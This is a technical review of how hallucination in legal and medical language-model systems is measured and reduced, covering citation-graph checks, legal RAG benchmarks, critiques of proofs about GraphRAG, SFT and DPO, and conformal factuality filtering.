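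The method of averaging also affects the ranking. In the first version's counts, 129 of Claude Haiku 4.5's 483 citations (27%) were missing from the sparse graph. This was the highest share of the four, yet Haiku had the best score. Each answer counts equally in the average, so an answer with many missing citations hurts the score no more than an answer whose only citation is missing.

Ovcharov concludes that no level of coverage makes this kind of check both valid and able to rank systems. The results support this for these four models and 100 questions, but the conclusion is too strong as a general rule. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave eight generations of ChatGPT models 92 legal drafting tasks and checked more than 8,000 case citations in two legal databases. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case didn't exist or had a different name.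 The rate was around 25% for early GPT-3.5 models. It was 1.23% for the best version of GPT-4o and 6.57% for GPT-5.1, a statistically significant difference.

Existence checks can therefore rank models when some of them invent many citations and the sample is large. Case citations also make the test harder to pass by luck, because a made-up case name and page reference will seldom match a real case. In a code with 1,000 articles, by contrast, any number up to 1,000 will usually name a real article.

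### Looking up the missing citations

The first version of the paper also tested LEX Chat, Ovcharov's own legal assistant, which retrieves court decisions and legislation before it answers. The sparse graph lacked 54 of the distinct citations in LEX Chat's answers, which made them look like hallucinations. Ovcharov checked them against a separate database of legislation and found that all 54 were real articles. He found 32 immediately and the other 22 after adding codes that the database had lacked, including the Family Code and the Labour Code.

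The June version treated this as evidence that the measure was conservative, since it raised false alarms but supposedly missed no invented citations, while the August version treats it as evidence that the measure had failed. The 54 citations came from LEX Chat, not from the four ranked models, so the dense graph, rather than the look-up, directly tests the citations that counted against those models.

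Of the four citations missing from the dense graph, two had article numbers higher than any in their codes, so the models had clearly invented them. Another was to a real article that the graph lacked, and the fourth remained unclear. The models may have invented more citations than the check caught, because the dense graph contains errors. Ukraine's Constitution has 161 articles, but the graph includes "constitutional" articles with higher numbers, so a model could have invented one of those and still passed the check.

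American case law has the same coverage problem. Liu and colleagues had AI agents look for fabricated citations in legal briefs, using the free database CourtListener and the web. The test included 132 correct citations that a CourtListener look-up didn't find. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly marked 66% of them as hallucinated, and GPT-5 25%. GPT-5 confirmed another 40 of the 132 through other searches. A checker needs a third verdict, "not found", and a second source to search before it calls a citation false.

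### One graph for training, retrieval and scoring

LEX Chat had the highest score in the first version of the paper, 0.873, but Ovcharov excluded it from the revised ranking. LEX Chat's search index and the judging graph came from the same collection of court decisions. Retrieval steers the system towards articles that those decisions cite, which are also the most likely to be in the graph. LEX Chat could therefore gain an advantage even by choosing irrelevant articles. It also ran on a different model, Claude Sonnet 4, so its score couldn't show the effect of retrieval.

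Training on the graph as well makes the problem worse. Suppose that a test has 100 questions, and that the graph has the right answer to 80, a wrong answer to 10 and no answer to the other 10. One model has learned to repeat the graph and decline when it finds nothing. An expert answers all 100 questions correctly:

| | Answers given | Counted as wrong by the graph check | Actually wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
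| Model that repeats the graph | 90 | 0 | 10 |
| Expert | 100 | 20 | 0 |

The model gets a perfect score although one in nine of its answers is wrong, and the expert appears to hallucinate 20% of the time. More training on the graph can't reveal the ten errors, because retrieval supplies them, the preference pairs reward them and the final check marks them as correct.

The model's perfect score is still a valid measure of faithfulness to the graph. A claim about factual accuracy needs a source that the developers didn't use to build the graph, such as the legislation database in Ovcharov's check. Developers should look up a sample of both accepted and rejected answers in that source, since errors that the model shares with the graph will be among the accepted answers. This check is especially important for ZhiFangDanTai, because its graph, its training answers and one of its two test sets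 all came from the same formula records.

Ovcharov's experiment also suggests an easy check on the scoring. Developers can remove part of the graph used for scoring and score the same answers again. If the hallucination rate changes sharply, that rate depends heavily on the graph's coverage.

### Citation Grounding DPO

Ovcharov also used the citation graph to make preference pairs, a method he calls Citation Grounding DPO. He selected 2,244 court decisions with at least three citations each and made one pair from each decision. The chosen text has the correct citations, and the rejected text has one citation that a program has changed in one of four ways:

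| Change | Example | Possible clue |
|---|---|---|
| Another article of the same code | Article 625 of the Civil Code becomes Article 130 | Courts may cite the new article less often |
| Another code | Article 625 of the Civil Code becomes Article 625 of the Criminal Code | The code doesn't fit the surrounding text |
| Invented article | Article 625 of the Civil Code becomes Article 9999 | The number is too high |
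| Law from after the decision | A decision from 2015 cites a law from 2023 | In practice, the same as changing the code |

The method needs no lawyers to label the pairs. Ovcharov trained Qwen2.5-3B on 1,795 of the pairs and tested it on 224 others. Over three training runs, it preferred the correct text in 99.7% of the test pairs on average. (The June version reported 98.5% for a 7B model with different settings, but the revision states that no such run exists.)

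The high accuracy probably reflects an easy task. In about a quarter of the pairs, the invented article has a number between 9000 and 9999, far above any real one, so the model can reject any citation numbered in that range. In about half, the changed citation names an unrelated code, and the model can detect the mismatch without having learned the article's content. For the remaining quarter, where the code stays the same, it may have learned which articles courts cite most often. Accuracy passed 95% after only 30 of the 339 training steps, which would be surprisingly fast if the model were learning which provision governs each dispute.

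Ovcharov tested whether the trained model could choose between two finished texts, not whether it invents fewer citations when it writes its own answers. A model can learn to reject Article 9999 without becoming less likely to cite the wrong article between 1 and 1,000. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that this training reduces hallucination.

A better version would use harder changes, such as replacing an article with its neighbour in the same chapter or with a provision repealed by the date of the decision. It would also need a better final test than citation grounding. The four commercial models produced 1,108 citations, and only four were missing from the dense graph, so even perfect training could hardly have improved their scores. The remaining errors to reduce are real articles cited for the wrong purpose.

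### Real sources that don't support the answer

*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) gives an example of such an error. Someone who has lost a federal civil case against the US Department of Veterans Affairs asks whether the deadline for an appeal is 30 days. A model answers yes and cites a real, on-topic rule that sets a 30-day deadline for ordinary civil cases. The answer is wrong because another part of the same rule allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party.

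The best-known study of commercial legal research tools, *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), counts such errors. It defines a response as hallucinated if it is incorrect or misgrounded. An incorrect response contains a false statement. A misgrounded one cites a source that doesn't apply or doesn't support the statement it is cited for.

The researchers put 202 questions to three tools that use retrieval and scored the answers by hand. A second person who independently scored a sample agreed with the original verdict 85% of the time. The figures are percentages of all responses:

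| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65 | 18 | 17 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42 | 25 | 33 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20 | 62 | 17 |

Incomplete answers are refusals, irrelevant responses or correct statements without a source. Ask Practical Law AI had the same hallucination rate as Lexis+ AI mainly because it gave so many incomplete answers. Excluding those, nearly half of its answers were hallucinated.

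These rates aren't comparable with citation grounding, which measures the share of citations missing from a graph. Lexis+ AI, for instance, described a court ruling as good law and cited the later case that overturned it. Both cases exist, so the answer would have passed an existence check.

The tools date from spring 2024, and newer results are mixed. Vals AI's *VLAIR* compared three other legal products and ChatGPT on 200 American legal questions in July 2025. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers blind, and all four systems scored between 78% and 81% for accuracy. Retrieval from specialist databases gave the legal products no clear advantage in accuracy, but they scored 6 points higher than ChatGPT on the quality of their sources. The study doesn't report a hallucination rate. Companies could withdraw their products before publication, and at least one participant is a Vals AI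 customer, so the results may not represent the whole market.

In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) tested eight research systems on European data protection law and a national civil code. The share of answers with at least one unsupported or contradicted claim ranged from 8.3% to 48.3%. The rate for individual claims was much lower. On data protection, 1.5% of the claims from the system that combined keyword search with GPT-5 were wrong in this way, but its answers averaged about 18 claims each, and 20% of the answers contained an error.

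The lowest figure, 8.3%, may be unreliable. It comes from the same system on the civil code, where the paper also reports that 16.6% of answers contained a contradicted claim. Contradicted claims are supposed to be a subset of the errors counted in the 8.3%, so the two figures can't both come from the same comparison.

In another recent test, commercial tools did badly, but the reference answers also contained errors. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) used 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance law in the American states, with reference answers from a survey by lawyers at the US Department of Labor. Westlaw AI got 58% right and Lexis+ AI 64%, while STARA, a research tool that some of the team had helped develop, got 83%.

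In 181 apparent errors, STARA had reported that a state had a provision where the government lawyers had found none. The team checked all 181 and found that the provision existed in 135 of them. Correcting the reference answers raised STARA's accuracy to 92%. The team rechecked the commercial tools on only three types of question, where 5 of Westlaw AI's 47 apparent errors of this kind and 3 of Lexis+ AI's 8 turned out to be correct. The 92% is therefore not directly comparable with their scores. It may also be slightly too high, because the team rechecked only disagreements, so a provision that both STARA and the government lawyers missed still counts as a correct answer.

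## Four proposed proofs and where they fail

Zhang and colleagues also offer mathematical proofs that combining GraphRAG with SFT and DPO reduces errors. A valid proof would be more useful than their experiments, because it would apply to other specialist systems and wouldn't depend on who marked the answers. They make four claims:

| | Claim |
|---|---|
| Proposition 1 | Adding informative graph summaries to SFT lowers the generalisation error, which is a model's average loss on new examples |
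| Proposition 2 | DPO lowers the generalisation error further |
| Proposition 3 | With GraphRAG and SFT, the probability of hallucination can't exceed the sum of two terms, which training makes smaller |
| Proposition 4 | DPO makes hallucinated answers exponentially less likely |

Only the bound in Proposition 3 holds, and only if the summaries contain no false statements. Small numerical examples show which steps fail in the other arguments.

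### Informative summaries and lower loss

Proposition 1 requires the summary $c$ to be informative about the answer $y$. The measure is the conditional mutual information,

$$I(y;c \mid x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\log P(y \mid x, c) - \log P(y \mid x)\big]$$

which is how much $c$ raises the log probability of the right answer, on average, for someone who already knows the question $x$. If this is at least $\gamma$, the claim is that

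$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{GraphRAG+SFT}} \le \mathcal{E}_{\text{SFT}} - \frac{\gamma}{L}$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ is the generalisation error and $L$ is a smoothness constant, which limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change as the parameters change. (The paper writes $\beta$ for this constant and also for the one in DPO, and then adds terms containing both as if they were the same number.)

The first step of the proof is correct. For an ideal predictor, which knows the true probabilities, adding $c$ lowers the average loss by exactly $I(y;c \mid x)$. Suppose the answer is yes or no with equal probability, and a hint is right 90% of the time. The best possible average loss is $\log 2 = 0.693$ without the hint and $-0.9 \log 0.9 - 0.1 \log 0.1 = 0.325$ with it. The difference of 0.368 is the mutual information in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

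Zhang and colleagues then try to extend this gain to models trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. They use the standard result that, with a step size of $1/L$, each step lowers the loss by at least $\lVert\nabla\mathcal{E}\rVert^2/2L$, where $\nabla\mathcal{E}$ is the slope of the loss. But they assume without proof that the squared slope is never smaller than $I(y;c \mid x)^2$. This can't be right, because the slope falls to zero once training has found the best parameters, while the information in the hint stays the same.

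The assumption fails after a single step in a model with one parameter $w$ that relies on the hint with probability $\sigma(w)$. For the assumption to hold, the squared slope must be at least $0.368^2 = 0.135$. It is 0.16 at $w = 0$ but falls to 0.044 after one step with $L = 0.5$.

Two more inferences in the proof are unjustified. Zhang and colleagues treat the model with summaries as if it were one training step ahead of the model without them, although the two have different inputs and come from separate training runs. This gives a gain of $\gamma^2/2L$, which they add up over many steps to get $\gamma/L$. The sum equals $\gamma/L$ only if there are exactly $2/\gamma$ steps, which is about five in the example, whereas SFT for ZhiFangDanTai took 7,500 steps.

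The final bound can therefore give impossible results. In the example, $\gamma$ is 0.368 and $L = 0.5$ is a valid constant for the one-parameter model. Under the bound, the loss with the hint is at most $0.693 - 0.736 = -0.043$, but a negative loss would require a probability above 1.

Dropping $L$ and claiming a gain of $\gamma$ doesn't fix the proposition, because trained models aren't ideal predictors. If a model trusts the 90% reliable hint with 99.99% confidence, its loss is 0.921, worse than the 0.693 it could have had by ignoring the hint. The actual gain is

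$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{SFT}} - \mathcal{E}_{\text{GraphRAG+SFT}} = I(y;c \mid x) + D_0 - D_c$$

where $D_0$ and $D_c$ are the amounts by which the models without and with summaries fall short of the ideal. Summaries help only if $D_c$ doesn't exceed $D_0$ by more than the information gained.

A more basic problem is that the proposition doesn't guarantee any gain, because $I(y;c \mid x)$ is zero. ZhiFangDanTai computes $c$ from the question $x$ and a graph that is the same for every question, so anyone who knew the true probabilities of the answers to $x$ would learn nothing from $c$. Random variation in how the model words the summary doesn't change this, since it is unrelated to the right answer. Retrieval helps real models because they don't know those probabilities, and mutual information doesn't account for this.

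Even a real fall in loss wouldn't prove that hallucination had fallen, because mistakes shared by the summaries and the reference answers don't raise the loss.

### DPO and the generalisation error

For Proposition 2, Zhang and colleagues define the preference strength as $\Delta = \log \frac{P_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x,c)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x,c)}$ and claim that

$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{DPO}} \le \mathcal{E}_{\text{SFT}} - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\Delta]}{\beta}$$

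where $\beta$ is now the constant from the DPO loss. They begin by assuming that training separates the two answers by a certain margin:

$$\frac{P_\theta(y_w)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} \times \frac{P_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}{P_\theta(y_l)} \ge K, \qquad K = e^{\Delta/\beta}$$

The proof multiplies two factors. The first is the trained model's probability of the right answer divided by the reference model's, and the second is the reference model's probability of the wrong answer divided by the trained model's. DPO makes the rejected answer less likely, so the proof takes the second factor to be at least 1 and concludes that the first must be at least $K$. That doesn't follow, because a large second factor can bring the product up to $K$ even when the first is below $K$. For example, suppose that $\beta$ is 0.5 and that the reference model gives the right answer a probability of 0.20 and the wrong one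 0.10, which makes $K$ equal to $2^2 = 4$. Training could lower these probabilities to 0.10 and 0.0125. The factors would then be 0.5 and 8, and their product would be 4. The proof would conclude that the right answer had become at least four times as likely, when it had become half as likely.

With the team's $\beta$ of 0.2, the conclusion can require a probability above 1, which is impossible. If the reference model gives the chosen answer a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.2, $K$ is $2^5 = 32$, and the chosen answer would need a probability of at least 12.8 after training.

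The last part of the proof averages over two cases with equal weight. The term is $-\Delta/\beta$ when $y_w$ is the right answer and $+\Delta/\beta$ when $y_l$ is. Since $\Delta$ is the same in both cases, the terms cancel and the improvement is zero, but the paper gives it as $-\mathbb{E}[\Delta]/\beta$.

Counting the rejected answer as right also makes this a poor measure of error. In the good outcome for the earlier question about the heating value of coke, DPO raised the probability of the right answer from 0.20 to 0.40 and cut that of the wrong answer from 0.40 to 0.10. The error as the paper defines it still rose from 1.26 to 1.61, because the model had become less likely to give the wrong answer.

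Zhang and colleagues add that $\Delta$ grows during training, which is impossible because it depends only on the frozen reference model. $\Delta$ can also be negative. In the coke question, the reference model prefers the wrong answer, so $\Delta$ is $\log 0.5 = -0.693$, and the bound allows the error to increase. Such pairs most need correcting, but *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, a 2024 paper on three language models, reports that before overfitting, DPO rarely reversed the order of two answers that the model ranked wrongly. It mostly widened the gap in pairs that the model already ranked correctly.

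The argument does not depend on the retrieved material coming from a graph. If it were valid, it would also apply to the team's ordinary RAG system, where DPO mostly made hallucination worse.

### When the chosen answer loses probability

The false step in Proposition 2 would matter less if DPO raised the probability of chosen answers in practice. Often it lowers it. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement and show that it can happen even with one prompt and one-word answers. Their prompts contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. After SFT on the chosen word, they trained each model with DPO on a single prompt. The table shows the largest fall during training, averaged over ten prompts:

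| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of chosen word | Words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Other spellings of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Another form of "No", but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Other spellings of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |

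The first row is mostly harmless, though it looks dramatic, because "yes" means the same thing as "Yes". The other rows are more worrying. Training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" made "Yes" more likely.

This happens because a model stores a list of numbers for each token, and tokens with related meanings tend to have similar lists. DPO moves the model in the direction of the chosen token's list minus the rejected token's. For "No" and "Never", the subtraction removes much of what they share, including that both are negative answers. The remaining direction may favour "Yes" over "No".

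Longer answers can have the same problem. Razin and colleagues used DPO to try to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of its own answers. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers in the pair were refusals. The training instead reduced the refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%.

Training on preference pairs that differ in only one fact, such as 640 and 800 joules per millimetre, may make the chosen answers less likely. Such pairs aren't necessarily the worst, though, because the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict the falls in likelihood in Razin and colleagues' experiments. Similarity in the model's internal representations predicted them well, and the chosen answers in the least similar pairs became more likely. A developer can calculate that similarity before training and discard the most similar pairs.

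There is a simple reason to expect some loss of probability when the reference model writes both answers, as it does for ZhiFangDanTai. Averaged over new answers drawn from the reference model, the change in log probability is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right] = -\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\Vert\, \pi_\theta) \le 0$$

where KL is a measure of the difference between two distributions and is never negative. Once training has changed the model, its old answers are therefore less likely on average, and the chosen ones can gain only as much as the rejected ones lose. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes an argument of this type which concludes that DPO inevitably makes chosen answers less likely. That is too strong as a general rule, given the results on dissimilar pairs.

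Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, found a deeper cause. DPO is meant to penalise the model for moving away from the reference model on any answer, but the same loss also follows from a version of the problem that penalises changes only to answers in the dataset. In that version, the penalty on an answer whose probability has changed by a factor $t$ is proportional to $t \log t$, which is lowest at $t = 1/e$. The best solutions therefore cut the probability of every answer in the dataset, including the chosen ones, to at most 37% of its original value, as long as some answer outside the dataset would earn at least as high a reward.

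This result describes ideal solutions, not actual training runs, but the experiments are consistent with it. The team trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts, with four passes through the data. Of the chosen summaries that lost probability in the first pass, 99.63% kept losing it in each of the next three. The model's own summaries also got worse. A judge model preferred them to the original model's 51.8% of the time after one pass and 34.7% after four.

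*DPO-Shift* (2025) also found the fall on test data, so it isn't limited to the training examples. But *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports that adding an SFT term, which directly rewards the chosen answer, largely prevented it. Proposition 2 would need to assume a safeguard like this.

### Missing facts and ignored facts

Proposition 3 is the most useful of the four. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that the summary lacks a fact relevant to the question, and $\delta$ the probability that the model hallucinates even though the summary has all the relevant facts. Then

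$$P(\text{hallucination}) \le \varepsilon + \delta$$

This follows from dividing the questions into those with complete summaries and those without. Questions with complete summaries contribute at most $\delta$ to the hallucination rate, and the others contribute at most $\varepsilon$ even if the model gets every one of them wrong. The paper's derivation is harder to follow, and it defines $\delta$ backwards, as the probability of relying on the retrieved content. If 10% of summaries lack a needed fact and the model departs from 5% of the complete ones, at most 15% of answers contain a hallucination.

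The real rate may be well below the bound, because models often answer correctly without being given the facts. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Sufficient Context* that leading models of the time correctly answered 35% to 62% of questions for which the retrieved text was insufficient. If the model in the example answered 40% of such questions correctly, the overall rate would be $0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.6 = 10.5\%$.

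The bound leaves out false statements in the summary. If the summary of a herbal formula wrongly says that it is safe in pregnancy and the model repeats this, no fact need be missing and the model has not departed from its context. With $\tau$ for the probability that an answer repeats a false statement from its summary, the bound on factual errors becomes

$$P(\text{false statement}) \le \varepsilon + \delta + \tau$$

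If $\tau$ is 8% in the example, the limit rises from 15% to 23%.

This third term could be large. In *Rewired or Gated?* (2026), several families of models followed a false but coherent passage 88% to 100% of the time. When the false claim was a terse substitution, instruction-tuned models were more likely to answer from their training instead. GraphRAG turns short relations into fluent summaries, so it may make models more likely to follow a mistake in the graph.

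Zhang and colleagues measured none of these terms. They claim only that SFT reduces both $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. There is little reason to believe this for $\varepsilon$, because SFT changes neither the graph nor the encoder that searches it. The tuned model does write the final summary, but it was trained to recommend formulas and could just as easily leave out more facts as fewer. Coverage can also be far worse than developers assume, as it was in Ovcharov's first citation graph.

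SFT can reduce $\delta$, but the proof doesn't show that it will. The best evidence is in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026). They fine-tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 29,000 examples, once with relevant context in the prompts and once without. Given relevant context at test time, the models trained with it scored an average of 5.5 points higher over 11 sets of questions than those trained without it.

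That gain came with two drawbacks. The models trained with context did worse than the others when they were given none at test time, so they would probably make more errors whenever a summary lacked the relevant fact. They also followed context more readily when it contradicted what they had learned before. On questions designed to test this, Llama 3.1's score rose from 60.7% to 72.3%. Following the context counts as correct on this test, but it would increase $\tau$ in a medical system when the summary was wrong.

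The length of training may matter too. *Context-Parametric Inversion* (Goyal, Baek and colleagues, 2025) found that a model's reliance on context first rose and then fell during instruction fine-tuning, especially when the context conflicted with the model's knowledge. The loss can therefore keep falling while $\delta$ gets worse.

Other studies give an idea of the size of the terms, although none measures exactly the same quantities:

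- Li, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Attention Patterns and Semantic Alignment*, gave Llama 2 7B questions about films with 20 graph facts that always included the one it needed. This makes $\varepsilon$ zero by design, but the model still hallucinated.
- In a test of medical RAG, *Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG* (2026) reports a 7.0% rate of failures because evidence was missing and a 28.4% rate of cases where the model had the evidence but overrode it. On general questions from HotpotQA, the rates were 5.8% and 42.3%.
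- *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) reports that models with up to 7 billion parameters failed to extract the answer 85% to 100% of the time from a passage that contained it. This is hard to reconcile with the untuned petroleum model, which is the same size and got 73% of its questions right, so the result probably depends heavily on the questions and prompts.

The balance also changes as a system improves. In *Legal RAG Bench* (2026), a better search model sharply reduced retrieval errors, and most of the remaining errors came from the answering model. Hallucination rates then depended on the answering model, averaging 5.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 11.3% for GPT-5.2. A team that has already built a good graph would gain more from reducing $\delta$ than from adding further relations.

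### Suppressing one wrong answer

Proposition 4 concerns a single rejected answer $y_l$, which Zhang and colleagues assume is a hallucination. They claim that after DPO

$$P_\theta(y_l \mid x,c) \le P_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x,c)\, e^{-\Delta/\beta}$$

Even if this is true, other wrong answers can take the place of the rejected one. Suppose a patient asks whether a formula is safe in pregnancy, and the model has three possible answers. The training pair prefers the right answer to wrong answer A:

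| Answer | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Right: avoid it in pregnancy | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Wrong A: it is safe for all adults | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Wrong B: it is safe at half the dose | 0.20 | 0.47 |

Wrong answer A is ten times less likely, as claimed, but the patient still gets a wrong answer half the time. The DPO loss has also fallen, and it would give the developers no sign of wrong answer B.

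Studies of DPO suggest that pushing down a rejected answer tends to shift probability from nearly all the alternatives to the one that was already most probable, which researchers call the squeezing effect. In the table, this would favour the right answer and could produce a better result than the one shown. But on rare specialist facts the model's most probable answer is often wrong, and DPO could then raise its probability further.

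The proof also conflicts with the one for Proposition 2. Correctly rearranged, the assumption about the margin gives

$$P_\theta(y_l) \le P_{\text{ref}}(y_l)\, e^{-\Delta/\beta} \times \frac{P_\theta(y_w)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}$$

Zhang and colleagues remove the last factor by assuming that the chosen answer's probability stays about the same, but in Proposition 2 they concluded that it rises by a factor of at least $e^{\Delta/\beta}$. If it rose that much, the last factor would cancel the reduction, and the bound would no longer require the rejected answer to become less likely.

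The proposition also applies only to questions in the 3,000 preference pairs, and it treats every rejected answer as a hallucination. If both answers in a pair are true and differ only in style, the bound describes the suppression of a true answer.

### What can be repaired

Proposition 1 needs a measure of information that takes account of what a real model can use. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) provides one. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be a family of models, such as all those that a team could obtain by fine-tuning a given base model, and let $H_{\mathcal{V}}$ be the lowest average loss that any model in the family can reach. The usable information in the summary, beyond what is in the question, is

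$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(c \to y \mid x) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(y \mid x) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(y \mid x, c)$$

This form, which measures what an input adds to a baseline, comes from *Conditional probing* (2021). Its value can't be negative, because the family includes models that ignore $c$. It can be positive even when the graph never changes, because a limited model may be unable to work out the graph's information from $x$.

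Usable information also gives a better argument for graph summaries than mutual information does. Rewriting facts can't add information in the ordinary sense, but *Data Checklist* (2024) points out that processing an input can make more of its information usable. A summary that puts a formula next to its contraindications could therefore help a small model more than the raw records would.

A team could estimate this quantity by fine-tuning one model with summaries and another on the same questions and answers without them, then comparing their losses on held-out examples. If the loss were 0.9 nats per answer without summaries and 0.7 with them, the estimated usable information would be 0.2 nats per answer. Doing this for ZhiFangDanTai would require a fine-tuned model without retrieval, which the experiments lack, and a graph that excludes the test records.

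This comparison measures a gain on one set of questions. Proving that the gain will carry over to new questions requires assumptions about how the data are generated and how the model learns. *Retrieval-Guided Fine-Tuning as Noisy Estimation* (2026), for example, studies a related case in which retrieved data are added to the training set. It treats the task as linear regression and assumes that fine-tuning finds the least-squares solution. Those assumptions are clear enough to check, but they describe a setting very different from a language model writing herbal prescriptions.

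For DPO, no comparable repair works for every set of preference pairs, because the loss depends only on the difference between two answers. Developers can reduce the risk by removing pairs whose answers are very similar or by adding an SFT term. Both prevented the fall in refusals in Razin and colleagues' experiments, and removing similar pairs worked better. SquaredPO, another loss, reduces the fall in the probability of chosen answers but does not eliminate it. With SquaredPO, only 4.21% of the summaries that lost probability in the first pass kept losing it in every later pass, and a judge model still rated the trained model about level with the original after four passes. Pipano and colleagues, who proposed the loss, prove that their condition is necessary to prevent the fall, but not that it is sufficient.

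Whatever the method, the measurement has to cover all the wrong answers. A team can sample many answers to each held-out question before and after DPO and count the false ones. In the pregnancy example, this would show an error rate of 50% both times. Tracking the log probability of the right answer would also show no gain. Tracking only the gap between the right answer and wrong answer A would suggest a large gain.

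Estimating the three terms in the corrected Proposition 3 requires people to check the summaries as well as the answers. For each question in a sample, an expert would list the necessary facts from a source independent of the graph, then look for facts missing from the summary, false statements in it, and statements that the model added. A language model could do part of this work. Joren and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro judge whether the context was sufficient to answer a question, and it agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples. By their definition, however, a sufficient context can still give the wrong answer, so this check could help estimate $\varepsilon$ but not $\tau$.

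Once a team has checked the answers, it can count the false ones directly and no longer needs the bound on the total. The separate terms are still useful because each kind of error needs a different fix. Missing facts require a fuller graph or better retrieval, training may reduce unsupported additions, and false statements in the summaries require correcting the graph or the model that summarises it.

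## Guarantees that can be had, and what they cover

Most of the proofs in *ZhiFangDanTai* fail, but other formal results can apply to a system that combines graph retrieval with fine-tuning. Each result limits one kind of error, under assumptions that a team has to check for its own system. The most direct method deletes doubtful claims to keep the share of answers containing a false statement within a set limit.

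### Deleting claims until an error limit holds

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, call this method conformal factuality. It splits an answer into claims, gives each claim a confidence score, deletes every claim that scores at or below a threshold, and merges the rest into a new answer. To set the threshold, a team needs calibration questions, for which someone has checked every claim in the system's answers. One such answer could look like this (the scores are invented):

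| Claim | Score | True? |
|---|---|---|
| Intestinal Wind Bleeding Pill treats intestinal wind bleeding | 0.95 | Yes |
| Its sovereign herb is dried persimmon cake | 0.90 | Yes |
| It is safe in pregnancy | 0.62 | No |
| The persimmon cake needs charring before use | 0.55 | Yes |

The lowest threshold that removes the false claim is 0.62, but this threshold also removes the true claim with a lower score. The calibration score for this question is therefore 0.62, the highest score of any false claim in the answer.

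Suppose that the team has 99 calibration questions and will accept a false claim in at most 10% of answers. It sorts the 99 calibration scores from lowest to highest and uses the one in position

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil = \lceil 100 \times 0.9 \rceil = 90$$

where $n$ is the number of calibration questions and $\alpha$ the error limit. The score for a new question is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. In 90 of those places it is no higher than the 90th calibration score, so the threshold removes every false claim from the new answer. If the 90th score is 0.78, the system deletes all claims that score 0.78 or less.

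The proof requires the new questions to be exchangeable with the calibration questions, meaning that they could have come from the same source in any order. It makes no assumption about the model or the quality of the confidence scores. The limit would hold even with random scores, but the system would have to delete far more true claims.

The 10% is an average over all questions and all possible calibration sets. With any one set of 99 questions, the actual share of answers without a false claim will usually be between about 83% and 95%. The errors may also be concentrated in one topic. If 5% of questions are about pregnancy, every answer to them could contain a false claim without exceeding the 10% limit. A team that wants protection for pregnant patients needs a separate calibration set of questions about pregnancy.

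Like FActScore, the limit does not count omissions. If a correct pregnancy warning scores 0.70, the system deletes it and keeps the recommendation. A medical system should therefore withhold the recommendation whenever the filter removes a warning. If the team checks the calibration claims against the graph summary, the limit covers only faithfulness to that summary, not factual accuracy.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4 with 50 questions from each of three datasets, and labelled the claims by hand. They scored each claim by generating five more answers and counting how many contained it. On biographies, the method removed about half the claims, and the share of answers without a false or unverifiable claim rose from under a third to about 80%. On mathematics problems, it removed only about 10% of the claims, and the share rose by about 15 points.

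### Tests with retrieval

Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, applied the method to systems in which a language model decides whether to search again, up to a total of three searches. The table shows what happened to GPT-6 Luna's answers on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. The numbers are per 100 questions, calculated from the averages in the paper:

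| Target share without unsupported claims | No claims left | Fully supported answer | Answer with an unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0 | 65 | 35 |
| 80% | 21 | 62 | 17 |
| 90% | 49 | 43 | 8 |
| 95% | 83 | 15 | 2 |

The method counts an empty answer as free of errors, so 92 of the 100 results pass at the 90% target. But a user would receive only 51 answers, and 8 of those (about 16%) would contain an unsupported claim. The remaining answers also contain less information, since the filter kept only 36% of the claims. Results were better on TriviaQA, where the same target left 74% of the answers non-empty and 89% of those were fully supported.

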